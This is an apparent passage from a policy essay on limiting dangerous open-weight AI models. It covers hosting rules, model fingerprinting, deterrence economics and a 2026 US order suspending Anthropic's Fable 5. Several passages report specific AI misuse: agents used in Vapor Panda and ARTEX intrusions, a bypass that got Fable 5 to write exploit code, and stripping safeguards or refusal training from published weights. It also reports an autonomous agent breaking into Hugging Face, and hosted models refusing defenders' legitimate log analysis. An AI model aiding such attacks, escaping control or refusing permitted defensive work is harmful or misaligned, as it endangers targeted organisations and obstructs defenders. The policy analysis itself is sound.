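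A duty on chip rental would be most useful against people who need K3's full abilities for weeks and have no chips of their own, which probably describes most small criminal groups. But they would need to rent only eight chips, as many ordinary businesses do. A rule limited to very large customers would therefore miss a private user of K3, and extending it to everyone who rents eight chips would burden thousands of harmless customers. Rental companies also have a commercial reason to make K3 easy to use, and several have published instructions for running it.

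Governments with their own data centres and customers of cloud companies in uncooperative countries would escape such duties. Identity checks also fail when people use somebody else's account, which already happens often enough to matter. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon found attackers who used ARTEX to steal keys to AI services, then used the stolen keys to pay for the search for more. A host can cancel a stolen key once it notices the theft, but its identity check will have identified the victim rather than the thief.

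### Recognising a copy

Orders to platforms and cloud companies would work better if the companies could tell which model they were handling. Fingerprints like those in torrents reliably identify exact copies, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Comparing the models' structure and weights is more robust. K3 has an unusual combination of 93 layers and 896 experts, and a model fine-tuned from it will usually keep that structure and most of the original weights. An investigator with the suspect file could therefore recognise many altered versions, even under a new name.

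A watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in a model or its output. The provider of a hosted model can add one to each answer as the model writes it, but someone running downloaded weights can skip this step. Developers can build the mark into the weights instead, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove or get round it by fine-tuning the model, editing the weights or changing how the model runs. They add that this makes it harder to trace a harmful text or image back to its source after an incident.

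Identifying a model helps against companies that sell it repackaged and people who upload altered copies to a cooperative platform, and it gives courts evidence. It does little against a private user, because the investigator needs to see the file or at least query the model. Even access to an attacker's records may not be enough. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's instructions to its agents but could not identify the second commercial model the group used alongside DeepSeek.

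### Repairing the targets

Defenders can also make a dangerous model less useful by fixing the weaknesses it would exploit. When Vapor Panda targeted a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 user list containing authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agent used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes. It then reached the internal network using connection settings from a sent email and another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak. Changing the keys would have closed this route, whichever model the group used and wherever it got the weights.

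The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* summarises CrowdStrike's mostly familiar advice to replace keys after any suspected leak, install updates on internet-connected equipment, limit what accounts can do and monitor every server. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Korean reporters that organisations could still detect and resist these attacks if they watched their systems around the clock.

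Repair is the only one of these measures that works against a government running K3 in its own data centre. But it protects only organisations that carry it out, and the Greek keys suggest that some leave known problems unfixed for years. Others may not have enough time. Chinese groups exploited several newly disclosed flaws within two to six days, according to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*. Some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Repair also works better against computer attacks than against other dangers, since nobody can make people immune to a new disease in a week.

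Restrictions on hosting conflict somewhat with repair. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders use open models on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks. An order that made K3 hard to rent would take it away from many defenders, while a well-funded attacker would keep using it.

### How the hardware limit weakens

People got LLaMA onto phones and laptops largely by storing its weights with fewer bits. That will help less with K3, because Moonshot already stores most of the weights at 4 bits and trained the model to work at that precision. Yotta Labs concludes that further compression mostly does not work.

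Better hardware will make K3 easier to run anyway. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and its newer B300 has 288, so the usual set-ups for K3 need 32 H100s but only eight B300s. Desktop computers are improving too. According to Willison (2025), a developer reported in July 2025 that he had run Kimi K2, Moonshot's earlier model with one trillion weights, on two Apple machines with 512 gigabytes of memory each, at a speed he called "actually quite usable". Four of those machines would have enough memory for K3, though it would run more slowly than K2. Old data-centre chips also get cheaper as companies replace them.

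Smaller derived models could undermine the limit much sooner. In distillation, someone uses a large model to produce many worked answers and trains a smaller model on them. The smaller model usually learns only part of what the large one can do, but that part may include the dangerous skill. The hardware needed to run K3 is required only once, to produce the answers. If the person then publishes the smaller model, everyone else can run it on much cheaper machines, and a later order against hosting K3 would not affect the smaller model.

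Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. But anyone who has K3's weights can still use the original model.

### Who remains within reach

After publication, an enforcer can still act against companies that sell K3's answers or build the model into products, since they have customers, bank accounts and offices. The enforcer can also act against many people who rent chips under their own names in countries that cooperate. For a model as large as K3, these groups probably include most private users in the first year or two, so enforcement after publication could prevent a good deal of misuse.

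The hardware limit is much less likely to stop a state espionage group such as Vapor Panda, which could use government chips or a domestic cloud company. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors because the models are expensive to run. The limit therefore keeps out many amateurs but few of the attackers with the most money and skill.

Even amateurs can escape detection by using smaller models. CrowdStrike thought one person in China was probably behind a separate ARTEX attack on South Korean financial institutions, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The FBI says attacks on such institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. If that attacker had needed K3, a rental company might have noticed him. But the FBI found that most ARTEX users chose DeepSeek's cheaper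 Flash models. A rental company can't report someone who runs a small model on his own machine.

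## Punishing a release or preventing it: a worked comparison

Measures taken after publication reach many casual users but few of the most capable attackers, so an enforcer would prefer that a dangerous model was never released. The cheapest way to achieve this may be to threaten the releaser with a punishment large enough to deter it.

Consider an invented laboratory, Alder, which has trained a model that might help people make biological weapons. Alder expects to gain $500 million from publishing the weights. The law forbids the release, and Alder puts the probability of punishment at 0.8. If *G* is the gain, *p* the probability of punishment and *F* the penalty, the threat deters Alder when

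*G* < *p* × *F*.

Alder has assets of $400 million and cannot pay more than that, whatever fine the statute sets. With a 0.8 probability of punishment, the expected penalty is 0.8 × $400 million, or $320 million. That is less than the $500 million Alder would gain by publishing, so it publishes. Better policing wouldn't deter Alder, because even certain punishment would cost it only $400 million. At a probability of 0.8, the penalty would deter Alder only if it had more than $625 million to lose.

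This assumes that the enforcer can't seize the gain. If the $500 million were cash in Alder's bank account, the enforcer could take up to $900 million, and the expected penalty would be $720 million, enough to deter Alder. But much of the gain from publishing weights isn't cash, so a court can't confiscate it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a release can attract users, undercut a competitor's product or establish a technical standard, while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

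The cap matters much less for a large company. One with $50 billion of assets could face an expected penalty of $40 billion, and it would also worry about losing its licences and customers. Alibaba's caution after China proposed its export ban may be an example of this. Threats are weakest against start-ups, individuals and anyone beyond the enforcer's reach.

### Why capped penalties favour earlier action

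Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making people pay for the harm they cause with regulating their behaviour beforehand. Its four considerations are who knows more about the danger, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Alder's case depends mainly on the ability to pay. Shavell's *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) extends the comparison to injunctions, taxes and criminal law, and sorts methods by the type of sanction, when the law acts and who brings the action.

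*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) distinguishes three times at which the law can act. The law can prevent an act, as a fence around a reservoir stops polluters. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when an inspector fines a hotel for lacking sprinklers even though it has never had a fire. Or it can wait for harm and make the person responsible pay.

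To be deterred, a person must have far more to lose if the penalty is for causing harm than if it is for the act itself. In one of Shavell's examples, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only harm, the person must have at least 500 to lose, since a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If the law always punishes the act, assets of 50 are enough.

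Now suppose that Alder's model has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A law that punished Alder only after harm would carry an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.8 × $400 million, or $32 million. Punishing the release itself would raise this to $320 million. The tenfold increase would deter many laboratories that gain less from publishing, but Alder would still publish.

A penalty can deter a release even when the harm would be very large, because it only has to outweigh the gain from releasing. But a very large harm does distort how much care the laboratory takes. Under the harm-only rule, Alder would spend at most $32 million on a precaution that removed the danger, although the precaution would be worth $1 billion to everyone else. A very large harm also makes each failure of deterrence more damaging. Shavell suggests that governments regulate nuclear plants and theatre fire exits directly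 partly because the harm from an accident could easily exceed the owner's assets.

Shavell recommends using fines first, because they mostly transfer money and cost society little, and turning to prison when the offender's wealth runs out. The threat of prison could deter Alder's directors even though the company can't pay the fine. It would do little to deter directors in an uncooperative country or an employee who leaks the weights anonymously.

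Using the same theory, Shavell also argues that sanctions after harm become more attractive when private parties understand a danger better than the state does, because the harm is itself evidence that the act was dangerous. Laboratories usually know their own models better than officials do, but a government may know more about some dangers, particularly if judging them requires secret information about weapons.

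Shavell concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that combining the two methods may be better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and some offenders can't pay. For Alder, a combination might mean a compulsory test before publication, with penalties for harm the test missed.

A legal ban is also much weaker than a physical barrier. If Alder's staff hold the weights, they can upload them in defiance of a court order, and the company still has only $400 million to lose. An order still removes any doubt that the release is illegal, can expose individuals to prison for contempt of court, and warns platforms not to host the files. But making the upload physically impossible would require controlling the computers that hold the weights, or stopping the training before it produced any weights to publish.

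### Twenty laboratories

Deterrence has to work on every laboratory that could release a comparable model. If there are 20 such laboratories and a threat deters each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that none of them releases is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 90%, the enforcer would have to deter each laboratory with probability of about 0.995. The same arithmetic applies to deleting copies of a released model, because a single surviving copy keeps it available.

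It is probably too pessimistic to assume that the laboratories decide independently. They all watch the same enforcer, and a threat that convinces one is likely to convince most of the others. If all 20 always decided alike, the chance of no release would be 95%. The true figure should lie between that and the figure for independent decisions, and closer to the latter if the laboratories are in different countries.

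A licensing system that stopped each laboratory with probability 0.95 would do no better than the threat of punishment, so the calculation alone doesn't show that prevention is better. The better method is whichever is more reliable against each laboratory. Any method that reduces the number of laboratories able to release a model also helps. With five laboratories instead of 20, the same threat has a 77% chance of preventing every release.

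None of the 20 has to be greedy or malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, examines groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates whether the action would do good, and some estimates are wrong. If anyone with a favourable estimate goes ahead, the most optimistic member in effect decides for the group, and that member is especially likely to have made a mistake.

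Suppose a release would do 1 unit of net harm. Each laboratory's estimate of that harm is right on average but has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single laboratory will then mistake the release for a good one about 16% of the time. Among 20 laboratories, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 97%.

A penalty reduces the problem even among people who mean well. If the threat of punishment makes each laboratory release only when it expects a benefit of at least 1 unit, each releases by mistake only 2.3% of the time, and the chance of at least one release falls to about 37%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members of a group give some weight to the group's judgment instead of acting on their own. This might achieve more than the penalty if laboratories were willing to do it.

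Prevention can keep a harmless model from ever being released. If several governments can each block a release, the most pessimistic one decides. The more governments have a veto, the stronger the case for making them agree on a common test.

### Whether the enforcer would carry out the threat

A laboratory that signs its release is easy to catch, so to estimate *p*, Alder has to judge whether the enforcer will still want to punish it after the weights have spread and no punishment can bring them back.

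In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that someone who makes a threat often doesn't want to carry it out once it has failed. The threat is credible only if the threatener is bound to act. Enforcers can bind themselves with mandatory penalties, prosecutors who are independent of the current government, or public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into a series of smaller ones, so that carrying out the early ones makes the rest believable.

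A punishment that recovers nothing can still be worthwhile if it deters other laboratories from releasing their weights. Suppose that by punishing Alder the enforcer loses 40 units in legal work, trade and political favours. The punishment lowers each remaining laboratory's chance of releasing by 10 percentage points, and each further release would do an expected 50 units of harm. Punishing Alder then prevents an expected 5 units of harm per remaining laboratory, which outweighs the enforcer's loss if more than eight are left. With 19 left it prevents 95 units, but with three it prevents only 15, and the enforcer would do better not to punish Alder.

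An enforcer who punishes releases only to deter other laboratories has no reason to punish the last one, because nobody is left to deter. If everyone can foresee this, punishing the second-to-last laboratory would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. This is known as the chain-store paradox, after a 1978 paper by Reinhard Selten. Real enforcers seldom know which laboratory is the last, so the paradox matters less in practice.

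Alder's release may reduce the harm that similar releases can still do. If its model is already public, a second model of about the same ability might add only 10 units of expected harm. Punishing Alder would then save 19 units, 1 for each remaining laboratory, well short of the cost of 40. The main reason to punish Alder would be to deter releases of the next, more capable generation.

Credibility is probably a minor problem for ordinary domestic fines, because prosecutors routinely punish people for things that cannot be undone, and a fine brings in money. Credibility is a bigger problem when the releaser is abroad and the available punishment is a trade sanction that also hurts the enforcer's own companies. Private enforcers can also lose interest, as Meta apparently did over the LLaMA download script.

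In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder drew a distinction that suggests an approach requiring fewer resources. He separated deterrence by punishment, which makes an attack more harmful to the attacker, from deterrence by denial, which makes the attack less likely to achieve its aim. Troops who can hold a border deter by denial, and their threat to fight is easier to believe because they would want to defend the border anyway.

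An enforcer can use denial against Alder by reducing its gain from release. Suppose the enforcer can credibly promise to stop cloud companies from offering the model and other firms from building it into products. If this cuts Alder's expected gain from $500 million to $300 million, the expected penalty of $320 million becomes large enough to deter release. Post-release restrictions like those available for Kimi K3 could therefore help prevent some releases, but they would have little effect on a laboratory that published for ideological reasons or a state that wanted the model to spread.

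### What waiting is worth

Even if the threat of punishment is perfectly credible, the enforcer must still decide which releases to try to stop. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A planner can develop a piece of wilderness now, which cannot be undone, or wait, learn more about what it is worth, and still be able to develop it later. Arrow and Fisher showed that the chance to learn makes waiting more valuable than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, even for a planner who is not averse to risk. Economists call this extra value of keeping a choice open "option value."

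The same reasoning applies to a release. In this example, publishing a model brings a benefit of 12 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. A perfect test costs 1 and identifies every dangerous model, and the enforcer blocks those models. In a comparison case where recall is possible, a dangerous model does harm of 5 before the enforcer withdraws it, and withdrawal eliminates its benefit.

| Policy | Calculation | Value |
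|---|---|---|
| Release at once, no recall | 12 − 0.1 × 100 | 2 |
| Test first, block if dangerous | 0.9 × 12 − 1 | 9.8 |
| Release, then recall if dangerous | 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 5 | 10.3 |

If recall worked, releasing first would be slightly better than testing, because the enforcer would avoid testing the nine in ten models that are harmless. Without recall, releasing first is worth only 2. The model and its dangers are the same in both cases, so irreversibility alone changes the ranking.

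The comparison also shows how effective partial measures would need to be. If some combination of takedowns, hosting rules and repairs reduced a dangerous model's harm from 100 to 10, releasing first would be worth 9.8, the same as testing. Enforcement after publication would have to eliminate 90% of the harm to match a perfect test, assuming that it also wiped out the benefit. That seems ambitious if well-funded attackers want to use the model, but less so if its main danger is casual misuse.

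Waiting has option value only if the enforcer learns something in the meantime, so a six-month delay with no testing just postpones the risk. Some dangers may appear only when many people use a model, which is a problem for advocates of early testing. Hosting the model before publishing its weights would reveal some of these dangers but not all, because users can't remove safeguards from a hosted model as freely as from one they have downloaded.

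### Imperfect tests and unnecessary blocks

Any real test will pass some dangerous models and fail some harmless ones. The next table keeps the earlier numbers and varies the quality of the test, on the assumption that a blocked model is never released.

| Dangerous models caught | Harmless models wrongly blocked | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 9.8 |
| 80% | 20% | 5.9 |
| 50% | 20% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 2.6 |
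| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Using a mediocre test is still better than releasing at once, which is worth 2. Using a test no better than a coin toss is worse than releasing at once, because it lets through half the dangerous models and loses half the benefit of the safe ones.

This comparison understates the value of testing in one respect, because an enforcer can later reverse a wrongful block but not a wrongful release. If the delay from a mistaken block loses 2 units of benefit instead of the full 12, even the coin-toss test is worth 4.5. However, AI models go out of date quickly, so a model released a year late may have lost much of its value.

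The results are even more sensitive to how common dangerous models are. If only 1% are dangerous, releasing immediately is worth 11, while testing every model first is worth about 10.9 even with a perfect test. With the test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 20% of harmless ones, the value falls to about 8.3. Compulsory testing therefore makes more sense for a small group of highly capable models than for every model someone wants to upload.

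The comparison should also count only marginal risk, which is the danger that publishing a model adds to what people could already do without it. If a similar model is already public, blocking Alder's might reduce the possible harm by 10 instead of 100. Releasing at once would then be worth 11, and a test would be pointless, because even a model known to be dangerous would bring more benefit than added harm. The 11 is probably too high, because the similar model would also reduce the benefit that Alder's adds. But if that benefit fell to 3, releasing at once would still be worth 2, compared with 1.7 for a perfect test.

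Marginal risk can also fall while the enforcer deliberates. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models perform about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If another laboratory will soon publish an equivalent model, blocking Alder delays public access to such a model by a few months. That delay may help a lot if defenders use it, and very little otherwise. The finding comes from one evaluator's tests in one field, and it doesn't measure how soon a particular attacker could get a substitute.

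### A model of who is delayed

Commey mathematically models the possibility that withholding an AI model delays defenders more than attackers. A state or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software usually can't.

The study compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model or limits it to approved users. Under a defender-first window, the developer gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. The study assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter some casual misusers.

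When a developer withholds the model, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. The chance of getting one in the next month doesn't depend on how long the group has already waited. If a group acquires substitutes at a rate of λ per year, it waits 1/λ years on average. The probability that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying this probability by the model's usefulness gives the expected capability that an immediate release adds for that group.

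The next table applies the formula to one year. It uses the study's illustrative rates for defenders and sophisticated adversaries, and treats the model as equally useful to all. Casual misusers have no realistic substitute for it.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Share of the model's usefulness that release adds after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 39% |
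| Casual misusers | very long | nearly 100% |

With these rates, release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps casual misusers most. Different numbers can change this order. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes quickly and adversaries slowly, and release adds about 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders. In another, the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, so adversaries again gain more, even though they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

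To rank the policies, the model adds up the benefits of access over time, subtracts the harm and discounts the future. It also subtracts a one-off cost for the irreversibility of publishing weights. In a simplified version, there can be a threshold speed of substitution above which release is better than controlled access. Let θ be the disadvantage of release if adversaries could never find a substitute, as a fraction of the total discounted harm they could do with the model. With a discount rate ρ, the threshold is

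λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

At the study's discount rate of 0.35 a year, a θ of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.35, which means release is better if adversaries would wait less than 2.9 years on average for a substitute. With a θ of 0.8, the average wait would have to be less than about eight and a half months for release to be better. If θ is 1 or more, as it could be when casual misuse or irreversible losses are severe, controlled access is better no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

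At baseline settings, the best-scoring option in the full model is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, at −1.067. Immediate release with safeguards is close behind at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted release at −1.955. The window leads only because the model assumes a one-off loss from publishing weights, which is irreversible. Without that loss, immediate safeguarded release would score about −0.73, ahead of the same window at about −0.86.

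Commey then varied thirteen of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded release was best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access, for example, was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

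Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The speed at which sophisticated adversaries found substitutes mattered less, with controlled access falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. In this model, the number of new amateurs matters more than rival states, although debates about withholding often focus on the latter.

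A head start for defenders is useful only if they finish protecting their systems before adversaries get a substitute. At the baseline rates, a defender has about a 72% chance of doing this within the 1.72-year window. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance within a one-year window is 11%. Extending the window indefinitely would barely help, because adversaries would usually get a substitute first.

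The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how withholding weights can slow defenders. An autonomous AI agent, which OpenAI later traced mainly to one of its own internal research models, got into parts of the platform's systems. Hugging Face's team wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the hosted models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. This is one incident, and nobody has measured how long the refusals delayed the team. Developers could also give vetted defenders a private copy or an emergency exemption without publishing the weights.

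The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured most of its inputs. It also leaves the user to supply a figure for catastrophic loss, which could outweigh everything else in the calculation for an AI model that might help start a pandemic. The study is therefore more useful for identifying what an enforcer needs to find out than for choosing a policy.

### How much evidence a block requires

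Buytaert (2026), an advocate of open weights, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that governments should block a release only if there is clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause than it is with existing tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving the release to another country. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparably serious, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse.

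Buytaert, who founded the open-source project Drupal, says he is firmly in favour of open weights, but he calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met his standard for restriction, though he expected that one eventually would. For less dangerous models, he would spread responsibility among developers, platforms, product builders and users. He compares this to road safety, where governments set standards for cars, license drivers and regulate bars.

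The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, worries more about restrictions than about open models. It argues that restrictions would reduce competition, raise costs and leave American developers less able to compete abroad. These are real harms of wrongful blocks, and the calculations above may undercount them by treating each release separately. But the institute doesn't address irreversibility, so its argument has little bearing on the rare model that could do very large harm. There are also commercial interests on both sides. As Commey notes, a company that sells hosted access profits from keeping its weights private whether or not this makes anyone safer.

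The larger the possible harm, the less evidence an enforcer should need to block a release. If a release has a benefit of 12 and a possible harm of 100, an enforcer with no test available should block it when the chance of harm is above 12%. If the possible harm is 1,000, the threshold drops to 1.2%. Requiring near-certainty of harm would therefore allow releases whose expected harm far exceeds their benefit.

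Buytaert's standard is less demanding than that if the clear evidence concerns what the model can do. An enforcer might be almost sure that a model makes a biological weapon much easier to build but see only a small chance that anyone will build one. Testers can look for evidence of the model's capabilities before publication. His second condition is harder to meet, because the enforcer must judge whether another laboratory would soon publish something equivalent.

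## A hosted model switched off: the US order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government got two AI models withdrawn worldwide, three days after their launch, by sending the developer a letter. The developer could comply within hours because the models were hosted and nobody outside the company held the weights.

The company was Anthropic, an American developer that sells access to its Claude models. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and ran behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

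Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever located (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reporting from a copy seen by Bloomberg). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

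### What prompted the order

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both this account and Anthropic's, which was that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known.

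Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from the series whose weights Moonshot publishes. If Anthropic is right, the order did little for security, because an attacker could have used Kimi instead. But Anthropic had an interest in getting its product restored and chose the tests itself, and Amazon's report is not public.

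On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried him, and whether his department had judged every model by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

Testing before launch had not prevented the problem. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had spent weeks beforehand attacking the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms, for thousands of hours in total. However serious Amazon's finding was, the government acted on it only after the public had access. An enforcer who relies on checks before release should expect to find some problems only afterwards.

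### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The power comes from Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The department can send these letters privately and without consulting the public first. It had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein it had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

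Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that these letters also do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The letters can therefore be issued quickly, but few people check the reasoning. Lutnick cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality.

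The larger legal question is whether Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner used Fable 5. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, because the user receives text and never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 the export-control bureau said that merely having potential access to technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

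The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can distil a hosted model, so access gradually transfers the technology itself. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. If that laborious process does not count as a release, distillation probably shouldn't either.

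Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build cyberattack software. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weaker basis for cutting off every foreigner, and Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

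A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, so the court may never settle the question. Anthropic had complied immediately, although it called the order disproportionate. It had recently filed to go public at a valuation of more than $900 billion, so it had a great deal to lose by defying even a doubtful order.

### How access came back

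Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when he withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

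By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to work alongside official testers, and warn the government promptly of serious bypasses. Axios noted that the government had not explained exactly how Anthropic resolved its concerns.

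In the same period, the government asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable. A host can add customers a few at a time and stop if something goes wrong, which a publisher of weights cannot do.

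The June order came close to the hypothetical case in which an enforcer allows a model's release, recalls it if it proves dangerous, and loses little by waiting. If the government was wrong about Fable 5, users were wrongly deprived of it for less than three weeks. That still mattered, especially to defenders who were using the models to find flaws in their own systems. A power that is this easy to use is also easy to abuse. Rozenshtein mentions suspicions that officials were punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and he thinks Congress should set standards for when the government may use such a power.

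### The same letter after a release of weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June and Lutnick had sent the same letter on 12 June, Anthropic could have taken down its download page and stopped serving the model, but it could not have disabled anyone else's copy. The letter bound only Anthropic, and because it required a licence for future exports, it would not have made the original publication an offence.

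A file can spread widely in three days. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Fable 5, but if it were 1.4 terabytes, a single 1-gigabit connection could have transferred about 23 complete copies in that time. The company said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of them had downloaded the weights, the government would have been looking for thousands of copies.

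The published model would also have been more dangerous than the one Anthropic offered. The classifiers were separate systems running alongside the model, so someone with the weights could leave them out. Fine-tuning could remove much of the model's training to refuse. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, publishing Fable 5 would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic's later repair, a new classifier, would not have helped, because people running private copies would not have had to install it.

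Lutnick could also have written to Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies. That might have kept many businesses from using the model, as hosting rules might for Kimi K3. But he would have faced a legal obstacle that gave the hosted Fable 5 much less protection.

### The exception for published technology

Section 734.7 of the US export regulations generally exempts technology and software that the owner has already made available to the public. Harvard Law Review links this exception to the constitutional protection of free access to information, and describes it as a plausible defence for Anthropic because Fable 5 was widely available. That defence seems weak for a model whose weights were secret. It would be much stronger for anyone sharing weights that the developer had put on a public website.

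The export rules are a poor match for what an enforcer can physically do. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users of a hosted model never receive them. Once a developer publishes the weights, foreigners do receive them, but the exception for published technology puts them outside the rules.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule did not cover models with public weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying that it stifled American innovation.

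Even while the rule was in force, developers could avoid it by publishing their weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that this gave countries outside the closest circle of US allies a reason to favour open models, because weights trained on US-controlled hardware were subject to the rule unless their owners published them. The exemption makes some sense, because requiring a licence for a file that everyone already has would mainly burden people who obey the law. But the rule did not restrict publication itself, which was the last point at which a licence could have kept the weights private.

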